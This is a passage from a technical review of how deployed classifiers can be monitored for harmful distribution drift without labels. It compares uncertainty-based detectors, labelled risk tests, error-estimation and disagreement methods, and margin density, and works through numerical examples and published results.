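Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a study of 420 models on eight tasks. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten images, improved calibration under shift but sometimes worsened it on familiar data. It also often worsened the calibration of ensembles. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single networks.

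Lower confidence can also help a detector by spreading the scores out. Suppose the highest logit leads by 6 on easy inputs and by 3 on hard ones, which gives confidences of 0.998 and 0.953. If the share of hard inputs grows from 20% to 50%, mean uncertainty rises by 0.013. With 1,000 inputs before the change and 1,000 after, ADWIN's variance-based threshold is 0.016, so it raises no alarm. With a temperature of 2, the rise is 0.040 and the threshold is 0.024, so ADWIN raises an alarm. Changing the temperature can't help if the classifier is equally confident about both kinds of input.

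### Classes the classifier never learned

A classifier has to assign every input to one of its known classes, so it gets every input of a new class wrong. Ideally, it would be very uncertain about such inputs. Hein and colleagues measured the mean confidence of several networks on images from other datasets:

| Training data | Confidence on familiar test images | Other images | Confidence on them |
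|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | Handwritten letters | 0.821 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | Clothing | 0.654 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | House numbers | 0.800 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 |

The digit network erred on 0.5 percent of familiar images. If letters made up 10 percent of its inputs and it got all of them wrong, its error rate would rise to about 10.5 percent, while its mean uncertainty would rise from 0.009 to 0.026. A detector might well notice this near-tripling, but an operator who read mean uncertainty as an error rate would think only 2.6 percent of predictions were wrong.

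Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to produce high confidence. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. Its confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different classes, so training on noise did not make the network uncertain about inputs that resemble its training data.

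Ensembles have the same weakness. Hofman and colleagues measured how often networks trained on ImageNet assign higher uncertainty to an image of an unknown class than to one of a known class. For unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, a single network did so in 77.7 percent of pairs and an ensemble in 78.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For more distant classes, the figures were 77.9 and 82.0 percent.

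The difficulty also arises with text. Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on ten newsgroups and gave them posts from ten others. Of the methods they tried, only ensembles consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups.

### Groups whose changes cancel out

An average can stay the same while its parts change. Suppose a classifier reads equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, and its error rate and mean uncertainty are both 0.10 at each hospital. One hospital then buys a better scanner, while the other's scanner begins to fail.

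| | Error before | Error after | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the better scanner | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hospital with the failing scanner | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Both together | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall error rate rises by half, but mean uncertainty does not change, so ADWIN does not detect the drift. The classifier is overconfident about the failing scanner's images, so they raise uncertainty only slightly, and the improvement at the other hospital offsets that rise.

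Perfect calibration would not remove the problem. If the error rate at the second hospital rose only to 0.15, uncertainty would match the error rate at both hospitals, and the overall averages of both would stay at 0.10 even though the second hospital's patients would be worse off. Even a monitor with every label would miss this if it tracked only the overall error rate.

A separate detector for each hospital would reveal both changes. But each detector receives only half of the inputs, so its alarms take longer, and more detectors produce more false alarms. The operator also has to know in advance which groups to separate.

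### More uncertainty but no more errors

Unusual inputs can lower a classifier's confidence without causing mistakes. If new cameras make 30 percent of a factory's images darker, and confidence on those images falls from 0.95 to 0.70, mean uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.125. If the error rate stays at 5 percent, the operator pays for labels to investigate the rise and finds no problem.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind in a system that recognizes actions in video. Removing half of the frames from EGO4D recordings left accuracy at about 60.8 percent but raised mean uncertainty from 0.803 to 0.813. ADWIN would signal even a rise this small in a long enough stream. The rise in uncertainty was informative on another dataset, where the same change raised it from 0.039 to 0.059 and lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 93.5 percent.

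Methods designed to correct overconfidence can create this problem. The distance check by Roschewitz and Glocker counts every input far from the training data as an error. They acknowledge that it can be much too pessimistic when a network trained on photographs is given paintings, sketches and cartoons, because many of these are far from the training data. It still reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 46 points, using confidence alone, to 26.

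The check increased the estimation error on wildlife camera photographs from 7.2 to 7.9 points. The data used to set the distance threshold lacked some species, so the threshold did not reliably identify unusual inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. That is reasonable for a medical system with auditors available, but an operator who can obtain only a few labels may use them up on false alarms.

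### Less uncertainty but more errors

Uncertainty can fall when inputs lose the details that made them difficult. Suppose a fault makes 10 percent of a camera's images blank, and the classifier assigns them all to one of ten equally common classes with a confidence of 0.99. It misclassifies 90 percent of them. On the other images, its error rate stays at 10 percent and its mean uncertainty at 0.10. Overall, the error rate rises from 10 to 18 percent, while mean uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.091.

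Whether measured uncertainty rises or falls can depend on which score the operator chooses. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reduced the number of video frames available to a model from 18 to 6. The share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 fell from 64 to 55 percent when the model stated its own confidence, but rose from 61 to 63 percent when the researchers calculated confidence from the model's output probabilities. A monitor using the second score would have shown slightly less uncertainty, even though the model had fewer frames to work from.

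### Classifiers that adapt to new inputs

Some systems adapt a classifier to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A well-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues describe in *Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization* (2021). For each batch, Tent recomputes the statistics that the network uses to normalize its internal values, then adjusts the scale and offset of those values to reduce the mean entropy of the predictions.

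Tent directly minimizes the entropy of a classifier's predictions. This can improve accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found fewer errors on distorted images. But it also means that a fall in entropy is no longer evidence that the predictions have improved.

A simplified version of the easy/hard example shows why. When the mix changes from 80/20 to 50/50, mean entropy rises from 0.405 to 0.584 bits and the error rate rises from 10 to 17.5 percent. If the adaptation only doubles every logit, confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.997 on easy inputs and from 0.70 to 0.845 on hard ones, and mean entropy falls to 0.325 bits. The predicted classes don't change, so the error rate is still 17.5 percent, but the classifier appears more certain than it did before the drift.

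In the worst case, the network assigns every input to the same class. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe such collapses in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* and propose filtering out unreliable inputs to prevent them. With ten equally common classes, a collapsed network could have an entropy near zero and an error rate of 90 percent.

An operator can instead keep an unadapted copy of the network and monitor its uncertainty. The copy's uncertainty still signals that the inputs have changed, but it applies to the copy's own predictions. If the adaptation works, the copy may keep triggering alarms about errors that the adapted network no longer makes.

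Learning from true labels also changes the uncertainty signal. In the loan experiment by Hofman and colleagues, the forest's epistemic uncertainty spiked briefly after the applicants changed abruptly, then fell as the forest learned from the new labels. When the applicants changed gradually, the forest probably learned fast enough to prevent a spike.

ADWIN may miss a short spike in uncertainty. Suppose uncertainty has been stable for 2,000 inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, then rises by 0.10 for 50 inputs before returning to normal. When the spike ends, the threshold for a split at its start is about 0.18, so the rise of 0.10 is too small to raise an alarm. Fifty inputs later, the threshold has fallen to about 0.11, but the average since the start of the spike is only 0.05 above normal. Missing the spike does little harm if the classifier has really recovered, but an operator reviewing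 the alarms would find no record of the drift.

### Attackers

Most drift is not designed to evade the monitor, but an attacker can look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Hein and colleagues tested confidence on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool a network, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. The network's mean confidence was 0.949 on the original images and 1.000, to three decimals, on the altered ones. In about 97 percent of pairs of one altered and one original image, the altered image received the higher confidence.

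The network's normal error rate was 8.9 percent. If 10 percent of the images in a stream were altered and the network misclassified all of them, the error rate would rise to about 18 percent, while mean uncertainty would fall from 0.051 to 0.046. Training the network on altered noise reduced its mean confidence on altered CIFAR-10 images to 0.633, but after the same training, confidence was still 0.854 for handwritten digits and 0.863 for CIFAR-100.

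In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) argue that ordinary drift detectors treat drift as an accident, whereas an attacker wants both to evade the classifier and to avoid detection. Their system withholds some informative features from the classifier that attackers can probe and uses them in a second, hidden classifier. An attacker who learns to fool the first classifier may leave the hidden features unchanged, in which case the two classifiers disagree.

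They found that this could reveal attacks early without labels, but tested it on simulated attacks. It would work less well against an attacker who copies legitimate inputs in full, including the features the visible classifier ignores.

Malware detectors face both deliberate evasion and ordinary change as developers write new kinds of software. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) propose a check that does not rely on the classifier's probabilities. It measures how unusual a new program is for its predicted class, then calculates the share of that class's training programs that are at least as unusual. If only 2 of 100 are, the share is 0.02, and the system may reject the prediction as unreliable.

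In tests that included Android apps, this measure separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the classifier's probabilities did. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2022) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and introduced faster versions, tested on five years of Android apps. An operator could monitor the share of rejected predictions as a sign of drift. But malware that closely imitates harmless programs would not look unusual for the harmless class, so it could pass this check too.

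Attackers could also send harmless but strange inputs to set off false alarms, triggering repeated requests for labels until the operator raises the threshold or stops responding.

### Errors to expect from each kind of drift

The table gives the usual direction of each change for a monitor that tracks mean uncertainty. The last row covers drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which no uncertainty monitor can detect.

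| Kind of drift | Error rate | Mean uncertainty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs that the classifier recognizes as hard | Rises | Rises | Correct alarm |
| Unfamiliar inputs and an overconfident classifier | Rises | Rises too little | Late or missed alarm |
| Inputs far outside the training range, with a ReLU network | Usually rises | Often falls | Missed drift, or an apparent improvement |
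| Inputs of an unknown class | Rises | Usually rises, but by less | Late or missed alarm |
| Opposite changes in different groups | Rises overall or in one group | May stay the same | Missed drift |
| Unusual inputs that the classifier still gets right | Stays the same | Rises | False alarm |
| Any input change, with adaptation that minimizes entropy | Rises or falls | Held down by the adaptation | Missed drift |
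| Abrupt input change, with a classifier that learns from labels | Rises, then may recover | Epistemic part rises briefly | Missed or short-lived signal |
| Attack with confident errors | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Missed drift, or an apparent improvement |
| New relation between inputs and labels, same inputs | Rises or falls | Stays the same | Missed drift if the error rate rises |

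## Can a monitor without labels raise alarms only for harmful drift?

A monitor without labels can limit its alarms to harmful drift only under an assumption about the new data that can't be confirmed without labels. If labels are available, the operator can measure the error rate and ignore any change that keeps it within a chosen tolerance. Several recent methods apply the same test to errors estimated from the inputs instead of measured ones. Others look for inputs on which equally good classifiers disagree.

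### The labelled test

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the error rate since deployment with the error rate before it:

1. The operator measures the error rate on held-back labelled data and adds a margin for chance. The result, U, is an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, the software computes the average error rate since deployment and subtracts a margin for chance. The result, L, is a lower bound on the error rate in use.
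3. The software raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

Suppose a classifier errs on 10 percent of 1,000 held-back inputs. In a similar simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the margin for that many inputs was about 2.5 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, L has to exceed 17.5 percent for the test to raise an alarm. In the easy/hard example, the error rate rises to exactly 17.5 percent, so the test would probably miss the change even though the 7.5-point rise exceeds the tolerance. With 10,000 held-back inputs, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 points, and the test could detect the change after several thousand labels.

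The test doesn't raise alarms for improvements or small rises in the error rate, however much the inputs change. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied it to a network trained on handwritten digits, allowing the error rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points, and distorted the digits in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently caused alarms, although people would probably consider it the mildest of the distortions.

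### Confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence bound is reliable at one sample size chosen in advance. If the operator recomputes it after every input, each recomputation is another chance for an error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with random zeros and ones, using a standard bound that should fail 10 percent of the time. When they recomputed it continuously, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10 percent of runs.

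A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with a stated probability:

P(average error rate up to t ≥ L_t, for every t) ≥ 1 − δ_T

The upper bound U fails with probability at most δ_S. A false alarm can occur only if U or some L_t fails, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ_S + δ_T. If both are 0.025, the limit is 5 percent, however long the monitor runs. ADWIN's δ, by contrast, limits the probability of a false alarm at each test, so the expected number of false alarms can grow with the length of the stream.

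A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the total allowance δ among the tests. If test number t receives 6δ/(π²t²), the shares add up to δ, but the bounds are wide. After 1,000 values with δ = 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points for a single test and 9.5 points for the sequence. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter sequences that adapt to the variance of the errors and take advantage of the overlap between successive averages.

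The guarantee requires independent inputs and errors with a fixed upper limit, but it allows the distribution to keep changing. As with ADWIN, it is less reliable when successive inputs resemble each other.

Averaging over the whole run also slows the test. If a classifier errs on 10 percent of its first 10,000 inputs and on 20 percent afterwards, the average takes another 10,000 inputs to reach 15 percent. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every input and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ inputs before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another solution, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

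### Estimating errors with a second model

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the labelled test to streams without labels:

1. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input.
2. On other labelled data, they choose one threshold that defines a high true error and another for the estimated error. The software flags every input whose estimated error is above its threshold. At most 20 percent of the flagged inputs may have a low true error, and within that limit they choose the thresholds that catch the most high errors.
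3. In use, the software tracks the share of flagged inputs. It subtracts the share that was flagged by mistake in the labelled data, and a confidence sequence turns the result into a lower bound on the share of high errors.
4. The software raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original share, plus a tolerance.

Suppose the software flags 20 percent of the labelled inputs, made up of 16 percent with high errors and 4 percent with low errors. It misses another 9 percent with high errors, so 25 percent of the labelled inputs have high errors in total. In use, the share of inputs it flags rises to 30 percent. Ignoring the margins for chance, the estimated share with high errors is then at least 30 − 4 = 26 percent.

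Amoukou and colleagues describe two versions of the final comparison. The first compares the 26 percent with all the original high errors, 25 percent, and barely registers a change. The second compares it with only the original high errors that the software caught, 16 percent, and is much more sensitive. However, the second version can also raise an alarm when the total has not changed. If the software now catches 20 percent and misses 5 percent, the total is still 25 percent, but the high errors it catches have risen from 16 percent to 20 percent.

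The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs the software flags despite a low error, averaged over the run so far, does not rise above its original level, which is 4 percent in the example. Checking this assumption requires the true errors of the flagged inputs, and therefore their labels. If the model gets all the newly flagged inputs right, the share of high errors is still 25 percent, but the estimate is 26 percent.

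Even ordinary virtual drift can break the assumption. If the flagged kinds of input become 50 percent more common, and the same proportion of them have high errors, the share of all inputs flagged by mistake rises from 4 to 6 percent. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their tests, but most violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

### How well error estimation works

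Amoukou and colleagues compared their quantile method with a mean version, which averages the estimated errors. They used four datasets, on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. To create shifts, they removed most examples of certain kinds from the training data, then gradually brought those kinds back in the deployment data. They also tested both versions on US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and years.

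Power is the share of harmful shifts that cause an alarm, and the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that are false.

| Shifts | Version | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, four datasets | Quantile | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Artificial, four datasets | Mean | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Census, across states and years | Quantile | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| Census, across states and years | Mean | 0.01 | 0.19 |

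The results on artificial shifts don't directly compare the quantile and mean versions, because each had its own definition of harm. A shift counted as harmful for a version if that version raised an alarm when given the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful for the quantile version but only 1,218 for the mean version. The quantile version's power of 0.83 therefore measures how closely it matches its labelled counterpart, rather than how many rises in average error it detects.

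For both versions, the census test counted a shift as harmful if it raised the model's error by any amount. The quantile version missed slightly more than half of the harmful shifts, but only about one in 50 of its alarms was false. The proportion of false alarms might be higher for an operator who tolerates a rise of a few points, because alarms for smaller rises would also count as false.

On the artificial shifts, the second model explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in the true errors, but this was enough to separate many high errors from low ones. This was partly because the missing training data had made the first model clearly weaker on certain groups.

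### Plain uncertainty instead of a second model

Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with the error could replace the second model's estimates. For a well-calibrated classifier with two classes, they suggest flagging predictions whose probability is near 0.5.

This conflicts with their own limit on mistaken flags if an error means a wrong class. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a calibrated classifier is right at least half the time even on its least certain predictions. At least half of the flagged inputs would then be classified correctly, well above the 20 percent limit. A second model can do better only where it has learned to recognize weaknesses that the classifier's confidence does not reflect.

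Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use plain uncertainty, one minus confidence, and drop the 20 percent limit. Their monitor is for classifiers that adapt to unlabelled inputs, such as those using Tent. It needs no labels from the stream, only a labelled set from before deployment, which contained 1,000 inputs in their experiments. They choose the uncertainty threshold that best balances missed errors against mistaken flags on that set. They choose it again whenever the classifier changes, because Tent itself lowers uncertainty.

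In its strongest form, their lower bound on the error rate is

flagged share now − share flagged but correct before deployment

Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share of flagged but correct inputs does not exceed its original level by more than the share of errors that the monitor misses. They do not assume that the classifier is calibrated. Their assumption is weaker than the one Amoukou and colleagues make, because missed errors can offset mistaken flags.

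The assumption can fail even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In the easy/hard example, the monitor would flag the hard inputs, which initially make up 20 percent of the stream. The classifier gets 70 percent of them right, so 14 percent of the stream is initially flagged but correct. When hard inputs rise to 50 percent, the bound becomes 50 − 14 = 36 percent, but the true error rate is 17.5 percent. An operator with a tolerance of 10 points would get a false alarm. The mean of one minus confidence would have given the correct error rate.

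Schirmer and colleagues found better results on real images. They added increasing noise to ImageNet photographs and monitored a network with and without Tent, using two measures of error. Their monitor raised alarms only slightly later than a test that had all the labels. A simpler monitor, which directly replaced the error in the labelled test with uncertainty, detected the rise in error in only one of the four cases. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed in this experiment when the measure was the ordinary error rate.

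The monitor also correctly raised no alarm on satellite images from successive years, where the error rate rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance. On school portraits from later years, the error rate exceeded the tolerance and the monitor detected it.

Schirmer and colleagues' assumption held most of the time in nearly all their tests. The exception was an unadapted network tested on the noisiest images, where the assumption failed throughout. They attribute this failure to the threshold, which stays fixed if the classifier does not change. Most deployed classifiers do not change, so the exception matters more for ordinary uncertainty monitoring than for the adaptive systems they had in mind.

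They also made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate too high. Their monitor detected the collapse, even though collapsed networks can be very confident, probably because they tested each adapted network on the old labelled data when they reset the threshold. A network that predicts the same class for every input makes many mistakes on that data, so the best threshold flags nearly every input.

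Uncertainty worked poorly with two methods that adapt only a network's last layer. These methods rescale the layer's weights, which made the uncertainty scores too similar to separate errors from correct predictions, and the monitor missed severe shifts. The distance from an input to the nearest class center in the network's internal representation worked better than uncertainty.

### Disagreement between classifiers

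Another approach is to check whether the training data determine the predictions on new inputs. If several classifiers fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new inputs, some of them must be wrong there, and the deployed classifier may be one of them.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a batch of new inputs. Detectron raises an alarm if the new classifiers disagree with the deployed one more than they would on familiar inputs. It can work with as few as ten new inputs, but it needs the training data and has to train new classifiers for every batch.

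Another classifier can disagree with the deployed one even when the deployed one is right. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that remains perfect when its inputs move to a new region. Another classifier can match it on the training data but draw a different boundary in the new region, and their disagreement causes a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues also compared Detectron with their own method on 10,200 shifts in health data. On the largest samples, Detectron had a power of 0.98 but a false discovery proportion of 0.60, compared with 0.74 and 0.04 for their method. With samples of 100 inputs, all from before the shift, Detectron raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 tests.

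### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which avoids retraining and does not need the training data once the classifier is in use. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The classifier's last layer produces a distribution of possible logits for each input instead of a single set. The average of the resulting probabilities determines the prediction.
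2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of held-back familiar inputs and draws many alternative sets of predictions from these distributions. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's predictions. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The software computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls in the top 10 percent of the normal values, or another share that the operator chooses.

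D3M is more like an ordinary uncertainty monitor than it appears from its description. For each alternative prediction, it draws a class at random according to the sampled probabilities. Without rescaling, the chance of drawing a class other than the predicted one is exactly one minus the confidence, so the expected disagreement in the easy/hard example rises from 10 percent to 17.5 percent after the change, the same as the mean uncertainty. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues rescale the probabilities with a temperature because the last layer alone produces too little variety. Taking the maximum of many random draws adds noise to the signal.

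The tests of D3M used three datasets where the classifier was known to do worse on the new data: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected set of images for CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from other hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 10, 20 or 50 inputs, with the false alarm rate set to 10 percent.

| Dataset | D3M, 10 | D3M, 20 | D3M, 50 | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 20 | Detectron, 50 |
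|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 40% | 45% | 74% | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron on the tissue slides but usually did worse on the other two datasets. Its results also varied widely. On the heart data, its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs, and its average rate was lower with 20 inputs than with 10. With 50 inputs, a detector based on deep ensembles detected 64, 68 and 82 percent of the shifts on the three datasets.

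All three shifts were harmful, so these tests cannot show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records with a model that predicted deaths within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on patients from later years, and D3M raised few alarms. For a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52, performance fell as the share of other age groups increased, and D3M detected the change.

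### What the theory of disagreement proves

The theory behind D3M covers an idealized two-class version that searches every classifier that fits the original data well. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, which excludes real drift. Under this assumption, if the error rate rises, at least one of these classifiers must disagree more with the deployed one on the new inputs than on the original ones. The true rule is such a classifier, provided the search includes it.

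To raise alarms only for harmful drift, a monitor also needs more disagreement between classifiers to imply more errors. The proof that it does requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change and ε is the error rate allowed on the original data. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate can rise by at most κ. The condition therefore cannot hold once the inputs have changed, and the proof does not show that an alarm means more errors.

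The false alarm guarantee defines a harmless drift as one that leaves no well-fitting classifier disagreeing more than before, so it does not cover the perfect classifier in the example by Amoukou and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can miss harmful drift. If the drift does not raise the maximum disagreement, the detection rate is of the same order as the false alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

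### Disagreement on data streams

*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement among ensemble members can detect drift in models that learn continuously. The method splits each batch into two parts, and the ensemble predicts a label for each input. The method then flips these labels and trains a separate copy of the ensemble on each part. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares how much the members disagree in the two copies.

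Each ensemble had 100 small neural networks or 100 incremental decision trees, such as Hoeffding trees. The table shows the average delay, in inputs, for abrupt drifts on six artificial streams, with the number of false alarms in brackets. ADWIN monitored true errors.

| Stream | Disagreement, networks | Disagreement, trees | ADWIN on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF2 | 910 (4) | 2,840 (12) | 1,533 (5) |
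| SEA0 | 365 (1) | 2,025 (0) | 320 (2) |
| SEA1 | 980 (0) | 1,775 (6) | 1,680 (0) |
| SEA2 | 1,620 (1) | 2,275 (5) | 1,750 (2) |
| Hyperplane 0 | 685 (1) | 1,400 (17) | 190 (6) |
| Hyperplane 1 | 490 (0) | 2,000 (18) | 360 (3) |

Over these streams, disagreement between networks took an average of 842 inputs to detect a drift and caused 7 false alarms in total. Disagreement between trees took an average of 2,052 inputs and caused 58 false alarms. The trees detected gradual drifts sooner than ADWIN, after an average of 2,250 inputs rather than 3,375, but caused 36 false alarms to ADWIN's 6.

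Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the trees learn. A network can adjust all its weights to fit the flipped labels, whereas an incremental tree changes mainly by adding branches and rarely revises old ones. Its disagreement is therefore a weak indicator of whether new data conflict with what it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

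Their results also do not show that disagreement detects real drift without labels. The SEA streams change the boundary between the classes, but the standard generator leaves the input distribution unchanged, so a fixed classifier's outputs could not reveal the drift. The ensembles kept learning from labels, and the method used their current error rate to decide how intensively to train on each input, so labels still influenced the disagreement.

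### Conformal monitoring with labels

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with weighted conformal test martingales, which need the true label of every monitored input. An ordinary conformal test martingale ranks each example's score among the earlier scores and converts the rank to a p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

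The software then "bets" that the p-values will be low. In one bet Prinster and colleagues use, it multiplies its stake by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would grow the stake more than a hundredfold. Without drift, the stake stays the same on average, and the probability that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 percent. Like a confidence sequence, this bound limits false alarms over the whole run.

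The ordinary version also responds to harmless changes in the inputs. WATCH therefore runs a separate test on the inputs alone, which needs no labels. When that test detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new inputs. If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and the weights are accurate, the p-values return to normal and the labelled test raises no alarm. An alarm from the labelled test suggests real drift if the input test detects no change, and an extreme change in the inputs if both tests detect one.

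On a survey of medical spending, the weighted version did not raise an alarm for a mild change in the inputs that set off the ordinary version. For harmful real drift on three datasets, the weighted version raised an alarm after 116 to 190 inputs on average, compared with 537 to 803 for the labelled test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods only had to limit the average frequency of false alarms. On bicycle rentals, for example, the delays were then 156 and 154 inputs.

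WATCH does not limit its alarms to harmful drift either. It tests whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, so it could raise an alarm in the earlier manufacturer example, where real drift lowers the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would not raise an alarm for that improvement.

### Does the assumption go away?

The newer methods solve the statistical problem of repeated testing, but those that use no labels still assume that the inputs reveal the errors. The monitor by Schirmer and colleagues makes this especially clear. When each prediction is simply right or wrong,

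error rate = flagged − flagged but correct + unflagged but wrong

Their bound uses the old share of flagged but correct inputs and leaves out the errors among unflagged inputs. It is therefore valid exactly when

flagged but correct now ≤ flagged but correct before + unflagged but wrong now

This assumption takes for granted that the estimated error rate is not too high, which is what the operator wanted to find out.

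Calibration and the new assumption do not imply each other. In the easy/hard example, calibration holds but the new assumption fails. The reverse happens if real drift makes the classifier wrong on every flagged input. Replacing one assumption with the other can therefore help on some streams and hurt on others.

The assumptions made by Amoukou and colleagues and by Schirmer and colleagues also protect only against false alarms. When the company in the earlier mail filter example starts counting newsletters as spam, the share of messages that are flagged but correctly classified does not rise. Both assumptions hold, but neither monitor detects that the error rate has nearly tripled.

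No design can avoid this choice. In the earlier factory example, new cameras darken 30 percent of the images and lower the classifier's confidence on them. The classifier may still err on 5 percent of these images, or it may err on 30 percent, which would raise the overall error rate from 5 to 12.5 percent. The images are the same in both cases, so a monitor without labels raises alarms equally often. If it detects the harmful case 80 percent of the time, it also raises a false alarm in the harmless case 80 percent of the time. Without labels, ruling out either case requires an assumption about the drift.

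Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call the assumptions behind such monitors "difficult to validate" in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. An operator with labelled records of earlier drifts can at least measure how often an assumption failed in them, as Amoukou and colleagues did. This is useful evidence if the next drift resembles the earlier ones, but confirming that it does would again require labels.

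## How can a few labels confirm or replace an alarm?

When a change in uncertainty raises an alarm, an operator who can obtain some labels on request can check them and retrain the classifier only if they show that the error rate has risen. The detector by Baier and colleagues instead retrains after every alarm.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), a two-stage system that monitors the share of inputs for which the classifier's predictions are uncertain.

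### Margin density

A linear support vector machine computes a score w·x + b for each input x, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Its margin is the strip around the boundary where the score lies between −1 and 1. (This differs from the margin between two class probabilities described earlier.) Margin density is the share of inputs in that strip:

MD = (number of inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1) / (number of inputs)

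For classifiers that output probabilities, MD3 counts an input if its two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, which means a confidence of 0.75 or less. Decision trees often give only a class, so Sethi and Kantardzic trained 20 of them, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their votes. If 14 trees choose one class and 6 the other, the difference is 0.40 and MD3 counts the input. A vote of 16 to 4 gives a difference of 0.60, which is too large for the input to be counted.

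MD3 then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it splits the labelled training data into several parts, trains on all but one and measures accuracy and margin density on the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives a mean and a standard deviation for both quantities.
2. In use, it updates a running average after each input: MD_t = λ × MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × S_t. S_t is 1 if the input is in the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ = (N − 1)/N for a chosen N.
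3. It raises an alarm when the running average differs from the reference mean by more than θ standard deviations. The experiments used θ = 2.
4. It requests labels for the next N inputs. If accuracy on them is more than θ standard deviations below the reference accuracy, it confirms the drift and retrains the classifier on them.

In the easy/hard example, only the hard inputs have confidence below 0.75, so margin density rises from 0.20 to 0.50 when the mix changes. Suppose N is 500 and the standard deviations are 0.03 for margin density and 0.02 for accuracy. The running average passes 0.26 about 110 inputs after the change and triggers an alarm. The error rate on the next 500 labeled inputs is about 17.5 percent instead of 10, a rise well above the 4 points needed to confirm the alarm.

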